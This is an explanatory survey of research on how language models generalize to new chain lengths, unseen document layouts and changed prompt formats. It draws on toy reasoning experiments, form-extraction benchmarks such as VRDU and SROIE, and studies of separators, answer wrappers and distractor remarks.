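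Models trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter chain right and none with two, three, five or six letters. Given five letters, one model returned four. A rule that always produces four letters fitted the training data perfectly. Performance on new lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues joined the training texts together and cut them into blocks, which exposed the model to a range of lengths.

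### How much of the noise was a change of format

For the format tests, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the queries at rates from 5% to 30%. Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. They ran the same test on two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning them on the letter tasks until both scored 100% on unaltered queries. At a 5% rate, LLaMA3-8B scored 32.3% and Qwen3-14B scored 10.0%. At 30%, they scored 1.1% and 0.2%, respectively.

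Much of this noise changed the problem as well as the format, since deleting a letter from the string or one of the two operations gives the model a different problem to solve. In one published example, removing an operation from the query changed the correct answer. It also left a one-step chain, and the model had been trained on two-step chains, so the failure could equally be a failure to generalize to a different chain length.

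Insertion is a fairer test because all the original symbols remain, and it hurt performance the most. But the inserted symbol had never occurred in training, so the model had no examples from which to learn to skip it. Changes to parts of the query other than the string and the operations had less effect. Yudin's experiment is better evidence about format, because moving a sum to a different position on the line changes neither the numbers nor the answer.

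The failures on new combinations were easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues trained the models further on data that included examples of the missing kind, and about 1.5 such examples in every 10,000 were generally enough for the models to learn the new combinations quickly. They call this a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. It may also mean that the models already had most of the skill, because so few examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, yet the models then handled the rest. Unfamiliar arrangements of letters were harder to repair, and accuracy stayed at its lowest level when the test strings were three edits away from the training strings.

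### Wider training and longer chains

More recent studies of small models have had better results, mostly by making the training data more varied. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with about a million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on sequences of nested brackets. One task was to write down the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. Models trained on sequences of 32 pairs, always nested 16 deep, solved 99.8% of new sequences with that depth and none with other depths.

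In the next experiment, the training data covered a range of depths except for a block in the middle. Accuracy at the missing depths was 80.5%. It rose to 98.0% when the training examples also showed the solution step by step, with each step deleting brackets that could not belong to the answer. When dots replaced the content of these steps, accuracy fell to 4.3%, so the gain came from the steps' content and not from the extra computation they allowed.

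Models did worse on depths outside the trained range. When the greatest depths were left out of training, models scored 66.7% with written steps and 50.9% without. When the smallest depths were left out, written steps lowered the score from 39.6% to 21.6%. Shallow sequences take more deletions to solve, so these models had to produce longer chains of steps than any they had seen. Written steps help a model across a gap in its training data, but training may not have covered the format and length of the steps themselves.

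More varied training data also helps small transformers interpret new sentence structures. Earlier researchers had found that these models could not interpret a phrase such as "the pizza in the oven" as the subject of a sentence if such phrases had only been objects in training, and some concluded that the architecture was the cause. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, and the models got better at interpreting such phrases as subjects. Across many variants of the datasets, the number of different ways to build a phrase correlated with success on new structures as much as on new words. This is good evidence that the architecture is not the only cause.

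In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) report what looks like the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' findings. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on about 1,660 chains of three operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. The fine-tuned model solved 79% of chains with nine operations, while a version trained to answer without writing the steps solved 5%.

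Their theory explains why written steps can make this possible. If the model applies the same one-step skill repeatedly, a nine-step task needs no new skill. They prove that the error on the whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the single-step errors. The constant depends on how much the model writes per step, not on the number of steps. The basic theorem measures each step's error on the kind of input that step receives in the long chain. If training used different inputs, the bound needs an extra term for the difference.

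This further term seems to matter. The model got 99.3% of three-step chains right. If its steps were equally reliable in longer chains, it would get 0.993³, or 98%, of nine-step chains right. It got 79%, so single steps became less reliable. One likely reason is that the model writes out the remaining operations at each step, and early in a nine-step chain that list is longer than any in its training. The list is still useful. In a related test on seven-step chains, average accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when the steps no longer restated the current string and the remaining operations.

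### Rewards for the final answer only

Both studies trained their models on complete worked solutions. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model make its own attempts and rewards the successful ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analysed what a transformer learns when only the final answer is rewarded. Each query lists the links of two separate chains of points, in any order, and names a starting point. The model has to name the last point on the starting point's chain. It may write down other points first, but it gets no reward for them.

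They proved that the outcome depends on whether training includes easy cases, in which the starting point is only a few steps from the end. If a fixed share of the examples is easy, a simplified one-layer transformer learns to move forward one link at a time, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with chain length. The model can then start anywhere, including further from the end than any example in training. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with chain length.

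This is because an untrained model often jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it has a 20% chance of jumping at each step, it will complete a two-step walk without jumping 64% of the time, but a 30-step walk only about 0.1% of the time. On long walks, the reward is therefore nearly random whatever the model does, so the model can learn almost nothing from it.

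The proof also assumes that the model begins with a slight preference for moving forward, which stands in for pretraining. In experiments closer to practice, Ran-Milo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations ranked by how much reasoning they require.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy on new problems of difficulty 15 |
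|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row is the clearest case here of a model going beyond its training range, because its training problems were no harder than 10. Ran-Milo and colleagues write that generalization fails entirely without simple examples, but a score of 52.9% is not a complete failure. Training on very easy problems alone did not work either. Training on exactly the kind of problem in the test gave the worst of the three scores, although a natural reading of the error bounds would favour training data as close as possible to the test.

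### What pretraining changes

Commercial language models are first pretrained on very broad data, but most of the models in these experiments were not. Sean Goedecke, writing on a personal website, objected to drawing conclusions about reasoning from a transformer of about 600,000 parameters. The objection is sound when applied to Zhao and colleagues' general claim that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage". Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, which merely replaying training patterns would not explain.

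This objection is weaker against the mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The two models they fine-tuned also failed on the missing combination, where LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step chains, neither got more than 0.3% of the three-step chains right.

That fine-tuning was extreme, however. It took 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, about three million in all, in a rigid notation whose labels mean nothing outside it. Broad pretraining could contribute little to such a task, and the fine-tuning could easily have overridden it. Liang and colleagues used far fewer examples, more operations and familiar names for them, and their model went from three steps to nine. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered, but together they rule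 out both the view that pretraining always cures the problem and the view that it never makes a difference.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, give more direct evidence that different models can learn different things from the same narrow data. They fine-tuned pretrained models on long worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game. Qwen3-14B rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on a set of mathematics problems and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions, although the training contained no science. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started out weaker, rose by less than one point on the mathematics and about four on the science. Ren and colleagues conclude that capable models pick up habits such as checking and backtracking, while weaker ones mainly copy the length of the solutions. Qwen3-14B also became slightly worse at following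 instructions.

They also found that when models were fine-tuned on mathematics, scores in other subjects often fell at first and then rose above their starting level as training continued. A study that stops early can therefore report a failure that more training would remove. More training of the same kind would not have fixed Yudin's first model, because it could not learn what a digit at character 8 means from any number of sums at character 0. A commercial model has been trained on sums in every part of a page, so it should not show the same sharp drop in accuracy. Its gaps will be where even a huge collection of text has few examples.

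## Tests on forms and invoices with unseen layouts

Businesses receive documents that contain the same few facts, such as a total and a due date, in layouts designed by many different organizations. Researchers can therefore repeat Yudin's experiment on real documents by asking a model to find the same kinds of facts in different places on the page. Older extraction models performed much worse on new layouts if they had trained on only two or three. Performance has dropped much less for language models with broad pretraining, although fine-tuning on one kind of document can still make a recent model brittle.

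### How a model labels a page

A typical extraction system starts with optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a scan into a list of words and their coordinates. A model then labels each word. *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues, 2023) defines this task as using 2m + 1 labels for m fields. Each field has one label for its first word and another for any later words, and the remaining label is for words that belong to no field.

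The bank's form has three fields, so it needs seven labels. In the line "Monthly income 3,200", the first two words belong to no field and the number begins the income field. A field counts as correct only if all its words have the right label, so a model that leaves the last word off an address gets no credit for it. (What the bank decides from the extracted values is a separate problem.)

LayoutLM, an influential model of this kind, represents each word by its text and its coordinates on the page and combines information from all the words. It can therefore learn to find the income by the label beside it or by its position, the same choice as in the toy case with two weights. Position is a convenient cue because a page may contain several similar amounts but only one number at a given spot.

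### Registration forms with one template held out

*VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests models on form templates that were absent from their training data. It uses 1,915 forms from people and firms that had registered with the US government as agents of foreign interests. The forms come in three templates, and a model has to find the same six fields on each, including the registrant's name and the filing date. In the mixed task, the training and test sets both contain all three templates. In the unseen task, the model is trained on two templates and tested on the third.

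Each test has 300 forms, and each score is the average for three training samples. Researchers in this field usually multiply F1 by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Mixed, 10 training forms | Unseen, 10 training forms | Mixed, 200 training forms | Unseen, 200 training forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 36.4 | 25.5 | 87.9 | 70.5 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 69.4 | 54.2 | 89.2 | 72.0 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 60.7 | 21.2 | 89.8 | 62.6 |
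| FormNet | 63.6 | 50.5 | 90.5 | 77.3 |

With 200 training forms, all four models score about 90 on familiar templates. On the unseen template, FormNet scores 13 points lower and LayoutLMv3 scores 27 points lower. Wang and colleagues report a loss of 13 to 17 points, a range that excludes LayoutLMv3. LayoutLMv3 ranks second on the mixed task but last on the unseen template, so the mixed-task results did not predict its drop.

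Increasing the training set from 100 to 200 forms raised every model's score on the unseen template by about five to seven points, even though the added forms used other templates. Training on a few forms with the same templates as the test forms helped more. FormNet scored 85.4 on the mixed task after training on just 50 forms.

The two tasks use different test forms, and the held-out forms seem slightly easier, so the table probably understates how much the new template lowered the trained models' scores. *LMDX* (Perot, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports results on both tests for general models that had not trained on any of these forms. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, scored 65.3 on the mixed test and 69.4 on the unseen one. Nearly all the other untuned models also scored two to five points higher on the unseen test.

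FormNet's design may not explain its smaller loss. It links each word to its neighbours instead of relying only on the word's place on the page, but LayoutLMv2 also takes the distances between words into account, and it lost as much as LayoutLM. *Do-GOOD* (2023) reports a different ranking. On altered layouts of FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, LayoutLM consistently did worst and LayoutLMv3 did well. Neither set of results is enough to pick a design that is safe on new layouts.

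### Why the advertising forms gave a different result

Wang and colleagues also collected 641 invoices and receipts for political advertisements on television. With 200 training forms, every model's score drops by less than one point on unseen templates. FormNet's, for example, goes from 43.2 to 42.9. The study's text gives a drop of about three points, which does not match its table.

The scores are low because of line items, the rows that list the programme, dates and price of each advertisement. Line items make up nearly two-thirds of what the model has to extract, and the simple rule that groups the extracted words into rows often fails on both familiar and unfamiliar templates. These failures could hide losses on other fields. Averaging F1 scores across field types with equal weight gives line items much less influence. By that measure the models still lose only 0.7 to 1.5 points on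 the advertising forms, while FormNet loses 21 on the registration forms, so line items don't explain the small gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates.

The better explanation is the number of templates. The advertising forms use many templates, with only a few documents each, so a rule based on position would already fail during training. The models also read most fields well on layouts they had never seen, with equal-weight scores between 84 and 87 even when line items are included. These scores suggest that the gap isn't small merely because the models saw too few examples of each template and did badly on both the mixed and unseen-template tests.

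Some of the remaining errors came from the wording on the form. One new template printed "Station" beside the television station's name, and FormNet returned nothing for that field. On another form, the label "Invoice #" led it to report the invoice number as the contract number. Even a model that ignores position entirely can therefore fail on a redesigned form if the field labels have also changed.

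*DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) includes both familiar and unfamiliar layouts in its test set. Its 6,680 labelled business documents are sorted into 1,152 layouts. A quarter of the test documents have layouts that are absent from the training data, another quarter have layouts with at most three training examples, and the rest have layouts with more. The published baseline results combine all three groups into one score, so they do not show how much worse the models perform on unfamiliar layouts.

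### Receipts that repeat their templates

Laatiri and colleagues found that 75% of the receipts in SROIE's official test set repeated a template from the training set. SROIE is a set of about 1,000 scanned receipts from which models extract the business name, address, date and total. LayoutLMv2 had reached an F1 of 97.8 on it, and high scores like this on older benchmarks had made extraction look almost solved.

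They regrouped the receipts so that no business appeared in both the training and test sets, then fine-tuned 14 versions of eight models on the official and new splits. The average F1 fell from 94.3 to 85.6, and the best from 96.6 to 89.4. A large version of LayoutLMv2 scored highest on the official split, but a smaller model, LiLT, did best on the new one.

Laatiri and colleagues describe the repeated templates as data leaks. That description is fair if the score is meant to predict performance on receipts from new businesses. A company that handles receipts from the same shops every month would learn more from the official split, because its future receipts will also repeat the templates in its training data.

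The drop also can't all be due to layout. Receipts from one business have the same name and address as well as the same template, so a model could fill in two of the four fields from memory. Three of the models used only the text, without coordinates. They lost 10.5 points on average, against 7.5 for the models that also used layout. The text-only models could not have memorized places on the page, so they must have relied on particular words or their order. The experiment is good evidence of memorization, but it does not show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar layouts and how much from unfamiliar businesses.

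Most of the new errors were false positives. For the smaller version of BERT, a text-only model, precision fell from 92.4 to 77.0, while recall fell only from 92.7 to 86.2.

FUNSD had less repetition. Laatiri and colleagues treated two forms as sharing a template if they had at least 70% of their printed questions in common. By this measure, 8 of the 50 test forms, or 16%, matched a training form. Removing the overlap lowered the scores of text-only models by 3.5 points and those of the other models by 0.5. The FUNSD task is also more general, because models label text as a header, a question or an answer, and these look similar on many forms.

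A few labelled examples can sometimes restore a model's performance. In *Robust Layout-aware IE for Visually Rich Documents with Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), a model scored lower on invoices from a department left out of its training data. Fine-tuning it on 20 invoices from that department raised its score to 94.6, about the same as with full training.

### Language models on unfamiliar layouts

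Perot and colleagues, at Google, replaced the word-labelling model with a general language model, PaLM 2-S. Their system converts the page to text and adds two numbers after each line to show its horizontal and vertical position. The model returns each value with the position numbers of the line it came from, and the system discards any value that is not on that line. Before using the registration forms, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of other documents, including government forms they had filled with invented data.

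After further training on 200 registration forms, PaLM 2-S scored 92.8 on the mixed task and 90.2 on the unseen template. The gap of 13 to 27 points had shrunk to less than three. With only 10 training forms, it scored 86.9 on the unseen template, well above FormNet's score with 200.

PaLM 2-S still depended on layout. On the advertising forms, with 10 training examples, its score fell from 54.4 to 39.4 when Perot and colleagues replaced the coordinates with plain line numbers. A model can therefore rely heavily on position without being tied to one template, provided it has learned what position means across many documents. However, the template held out of fine-tuning on the registration forms may not have been truly unseen, because these forms are public records and the pretraining data may have included it.

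Sánchez and Cuervo-Londoño (2024), in *A Bag-of-Words Approach for Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices*, trained standard classifiers on 300 Spanish invoices with six templates. Their method converts an invoice to plain text and labels each word based on a window of eleven words around it, including which words occur there and whether they look like, for example, dates, amounts or postal codes. The most precise classifier, a support vector machine, had a precision of 91.9%, but only 67.2% on a template it had not trained on. The method does not use the words' coordinates on the page, but the words next to a value also change from one template to another.

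The real fall was probably larger. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, give 91.9% as the precision on familiar templates, but in the 2024 study that figure appears to be the average over the whole test set, including the new template. Sánchez and Cuervo-Londoño report a gap of more than 30 points.

Gómez and Sánchez gave the same task to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small without fine-tuning. They put three solved invoices in the prompt, all from templates with neat tables, and tested the models on three templates with more scattered columns. Gemini's precision was 95.2% and Mistral's was 91.5%.

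These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure the improvement exactly. The classifier's unseen template was not among the three used to test the language models, and it may have been harder. The invoices are also synthetic, generated by software from templates based on those of real suppliers, so they lack some of the irregularities of real invoices. Both language models are now several generations old, so current ones may do better.

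Adding examples to the prompt raised Gemini's F1 from 78.4 with none to 90.1 with one and 97.0 with the three from neat tables. Because the test invoices had other layouts, the examples more likely showed the model which of several similar values to return and how to write it than simply where to look. For instance, the dataset has separate labels for the customer's name on the letter and the name in the contract, and for the same date in different styles. A general model that does badly on a new form may have read the page correctly without knowing these conventions.

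Layout still affected the untuned models, though less obviously. With no examples, Gemini's precision was 86.9% on the template with the clearest tables and 77.7% on one with dense columns. Gómez and Sánchez attribute much of this difference to the PDF-to-text software, which muddles columns before the model receives them.

Examples can also mislead a model. *EvoKIE* (2026) describes failures of an earlier system that chooses examples by how closely their text and layout resemble the new document. Similar-looking invoices may follow different rules for the same field. In one case, the new invoice used the label "balance due", and the system retrieved examples with "amount due" and "due amount" even though better matches were available.

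### Checks and insurance forms

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) at the insurer John Hancock tested recent models that read the image of a page directly. They generated 3,748 images of US checks and used 2,998 for fine-tuning and 750 for testing. The models had to return the payee, amount, date and bank.

Patel and colleagues then tested four of the fine-tuned models on 400 Indian-style checks from a public dataset. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same kinds of model on 4,000 synthetic insurance application forms with 36 fields and tested them on 1,000 more. The table gives F1 for checks and the percentage of correct fields for insurance forms. In the model names, B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.

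| Model | US checks, no fine-tuning | US checks, fine-tuned | Indian-style checks, fine-tuned on US checks | Insurance forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.7 | 98.3 | 59.3 | 92.7 (fine-tuned) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.1 | 98.5 | not tested | 92.7 (fine-tuned) |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 50.4 | 90.6 | 78.8 | 29.2 (fine-tuned) |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.0 | 85.4 | 0.1 | 89.5 (fine-tuned) |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | not tested | not tested | 76.8 (no fine-tuning) |

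On US checks, the fine-tuned 3B version of Qwen beat every commercial system in the study, including GPT-5, which scored 92.8. On the Indian-style checks, its score fell by 39 points, and it returned the date "06/05/2024" for all 400 of them. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every check was from 2024.

That explains the year, a shortcut that no test on checks from 2024 could have revealed. It does not explain why the model also gave every check the same day and month. Its F1 for dates was 95.7 on the US test, so it could clearly tell one day from another there. On the unfamiliar checks, it seems to have stopped reading the date and given a fixed answer instead.

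Wrong dates explain only part of the fall. A model that returns one value for each of the four fields and gets every date wrong but nothing else has an F1 of 75. A score of 59.3 implies that it also got about a fifth of the other values wrong.

The new checks differed from the training data in more than layout. They came from banks other than the three in the training data, and they put the day before the month. Patel and colleagues also did not run the untuned Qwen model on these checks, so although the constant date must come from fine-tuning, the study cannot show how much of the 39-point fall came from it.

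Choosing a model by its score on the familiar form is risky. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored almost eight points below Qwen 3B on US checks but almost 20 points above it on foreign ones. It did badly on the insurance forms, where it produced usable output for only 32% of the documents. SmolVLM-500M had good results on the insurance forms but almost none on the foreign checks.

On the insurance forms, both fine-tuned Qwen models beat GPT-4.1 by about 16 points. SmolVLM-500M, a small specialist model, beat it by 13, and Patel and colleagues published a breakdown of that result by type of field. GPT-4.1 did about as well as SmolVLM-500M on the 22 fields with structured text, such as names and addresses, scoring 93.4% to the smaller model's 92.9%. On the nine checkbox fields, SmolVLM-500M scored 98.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 47.6%. Checkboxes made up a quarter of the fields, so this 51-point lead accounts for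 the entire 13-point difference in the total.

Some of GPT-4.1's errors were only in answer format. Its score rose from 73.8% to 76.8% when Patel and colleagues counted "true" as equivalent to "yes".

Dates on the US checks caused similar trouble for the commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 incorrect ones because it listed everything on the check that looked like a date. Fine-tuned Qwen models had learned to return only the relevant date. Patel and colleagues tried five prompt changes on GPT-4.1, including a format instruction and solved examples, but its accuracy on dates rose only from about 79% to 81%. The large gain from examples on electricity invoices therefore does not carry over to every document.

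### Narrow training or a general model

Using the method of Perot and colleagues but no registration forms for training, Gemini Pro scored 75.2 on the mixed test and 77.2 on the unseen template. FormNet, trained on 200 registration forms, scored 90.5 and 77.3. This training gave it a 15-point advantage over Gemini Pro on familiar templates but almost none on the new one. LayoutLMv3, trained on the same forms, scored 15 points lower than Gemini Pro on the new template.

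Narrow training does not always involve this trade-off. Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on two of the registration templates raised its score on the third from 74.9 to 90.2. The model learned from the training forms what the six fields were and how to report them, and this also applied to the third template. Qwen 3B, by contrast, learned from its training checks that the year is always 2024, which did not hold for the new documents. The features to examine before relying on a fine-tuned model elsewhere are therefore those that never vary in its training set, such as the year, the banks or the edition of a form.

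The choice also depends on how many documents a firm handles and who designs them. Patel and colleagues estimate that developing a fine-tuned model costs about $15,000, including $6,000 to label the training checks. With their illustrative prices, running SmolVLM2-2.2B on rented hardware becomes cheaper than OCR with GPT-4.1 only above about 440,000 documents a month. This estimate counts the development cost once, so a redesign that required new labels would raise the threshold. A firm that receives invoices from thousands of suppliers has more reason to use a general model, because it cannot plan for that expense the way a bank that prints its own application form can.

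Newer general models do well on short documents in varied layouts, but some still fail on long ones. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) contains 370 documents of 67 types and uses one list of fields for each type, however much the layouts differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Commercial models that read page images often stopped before the end of a long list. LlamaExtract, a specialized system, did well on both short and long documents, scoring 96.6% and 94.4%. The company that built the benchmark also owns LlamaExtract, so the system's first place needs independent confirmation.

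Zhang and colleagues do not compare layouts seen in training with unseen layouts. Outsiders can now hardly make that comparison with public documents, because the training data of commercial models are secret and may include any form on the internet. They would have to design new forms and test the models on them before publishing the forms.

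## The same question rewritten in another format

An invoice from a new supplier has a different layout from the old ones, but also different names, dates and amounts. With text questions, researchers can separate format from content by writing each question, with its known answer, in two or more formats and comparing a model's scores. This isolates the effect of format only if the rewritten questions are as hard as the originals and the scoring suits all versions equally well, and many published tests fail one of these conditions.

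### Colons, capitals and separators

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives a set of rules for producing equivalent prompts (the text a language model receives). Each format has named fields, such as "Passage" and "Answer", and the rules vary only the punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering around them. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew ten formats at random and included one or five solved examples in the prompt. The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format.

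The median spread in accuracy between formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In a task that involved sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when the researchers removed the colons after the field names. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score of 4.3% means that the format with colons pushed the model towards wrong categories, which is a different fault from failing to understand the passages.

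Part of the median spread is due to chance. With 1,000 items and an accuracy near 50%, the best and worst of ten equally good formats would differ by about five percentage points if their errors were unrelated, and by less if they failed on the same items. But a fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, which is far too large for chance to explain.

The spread also grows with the number of formats tried, because it is the gap between the best and worst scores. To search more widely, Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, which tests formats on small batches of examples and runs further batches on those that look best or worst. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, though the largest for GPT-3.5 was 56 points. A user who chooses one sensible format will rarely pick the best or worst one.

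Even small effects matter when comparing models. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least as much. *State of What Art?* reports a similar effect from rewording instructions in tests of 20 models. On one benchmark, LLaMA-based models matched those based on T5, an older design, when each had its best instruction, but did worse on average because many paraphrases lowered their scores.

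Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made an even smaller change. Their prompts contained solved examples followed by a question, and they varied only the character separating the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst characters on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

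| Model | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

(For Qwen on MMLU, the study's summary gives 23.5, but its full results include a lower score, 40.1% with a dollar sign.)

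Larger models were not reliably steadier, since Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest gap on MMLU but the largest on CommonsenseQA. Su and colleagues could make any of the models they compared rank first on MMLU by choosing the character.

Much of the difficulty seems to have been in separating one example from the next. When a line at the top of the prompt named the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Not every model has this weakness. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separator characters.

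GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. But its average across the 30 characters was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Su and colleagues scored the open models by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. GPT-4o's interface did not supply these probabilities, so they used a text-matching rule to find an answer letter in its written replies, after their first rule had misread the replies. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how GPT-4o phrased its answers.

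### Answers that the scorer could not read

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured this problem directly by counting how many answers the scoring program could read. The experiment used 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks and put each question into five wrappers, which are sets of instructions about the form of the answer. One wrapper asked for the bare answer, and another required JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Four models answered every version five times, producing 140,000 outputs.

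The index is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst wrappers, averaged over the seven benchmarks. It was 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. The share of readable answers varied by 97, 74, 28 and 0.3 points, respectively.

Phi-4's result with JSON shows how such a gap can arise. It began 85.3% of its outputs with the marks that open a code block, although the instructions forbade this. The program could read only 2.8% of the JSON outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. These figures give almost no indication of whether Phi-4 knew the answers.

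Mehta supports the explanation with a regression in which readability strongly predicts accuracy. The regression adds little support, because the program marked every unreadable answer wrong, so accuracy could never exceed readability. The experiment also cut off each output after 24 tokens, usually fewer than 20 words. One wrapper asked for reasoning before the answer and one benchmark consisted of arithmetic word problems, so the limit probably made some answers unreadable.

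Whether an unreadable answer counts as a failure depends on how it will be used. If the bank's software expects a recommendation in a fixed format, it can't use a correct recommendation surrounded by stray characters. The bank can easily fix this by stripping the characters or by using a setting, offered by several providers, that forces a model's output into a required structure. Neither fix would help if the model had misread the application.

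Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, extended the objection to prompt sensitivity in general. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt, and scored the same questions in two ways. The conventional method used a fixed rule, which for multiple-choice questions took the option with the highest probability. In the other method, the model answered in its own words, and a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

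With the fixed rule, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the 12 wordings. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier. The average correlation between rankings under different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

This objection applies to the older results too, because Sclar and colleagues mostly used answer probabilities to score models, as Su and colleagues did for open models. Llama-3.1-8B never scored above 53% on ARC-Challenge in the separator tests, even when the prompt named the separator, but it averaged 83% when Hua and colleagues let it answer freely. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 30-point gap between the two set-ups is much larger than the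 5.8 points from changing a separator.

The objection doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. Their verdict, right or wrong, was the same for every wording on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average scores hide this because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. However, even a low rate of change per answer could produce the overall figure. If each wording independently changed one verdict in 40, all 12 would agree on about 74% of the questions. For the bank, the refusal rate would then be stable, but a few applicants' results would depend on how an engineer phrased the instructions.

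Model rankings on GPQA also remained unstable. For the four open models, the average correlation between wordings rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues used 12 reasonable paraphrases and did not test odd separators with free answers. Their evidence is convincing for average scores under ordinary wordings, but it does not show that format has no effect on individual answers.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant remarks

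Another kind of rewrite keeps the wording and replaces details that should not matter. In 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which they built from 100 word problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers and filled in each template 50 times. The resulting questions keep the structure of the old ones, unlike newly written tests such as GSM1k.

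Models' scores varied across the 50 versions, and most models did worse than on the original problems. The researchers took this as a sign that models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

Critics objected to the statistics. Each version has 100 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of up to 3 points. The best and worst of 50 versions would differ by roughly 13 points by chance alone. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a lower average does not necessarily show that a model had memorized the old ones.

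A second test had larger effects. The researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by about 18 points for o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, and by 66 points for the small model Phi-3-mini.

These results describe models from 2024 and are no guide to how well current models reason about numbers, since later models have solved open problems in mathematics. But solving a hard problem does not test whether a model ignores a distracting remark. School problems normally contain only the facts a pupil needs, and a model that has learned this convention will try to use every number, as might a person who trusts the examiner.

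### Medical questions without the answer options

Exam boards publish thousands of medical questions with answer options, but doctors and patients usually ask for a diagnosis without listing possible answers. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 1,035 cases. Seven models received each case's findings over several turns and then gave a diagnosis. They averaged 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without.

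Some of this difference is luck. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/4

Setting this equal to 0.769 gives k = 0.692. Guessing would therefore account for 7.7 points of the 19.9-point gap between the two formats. For questions with five options, the same calculation gives 5.8 points.

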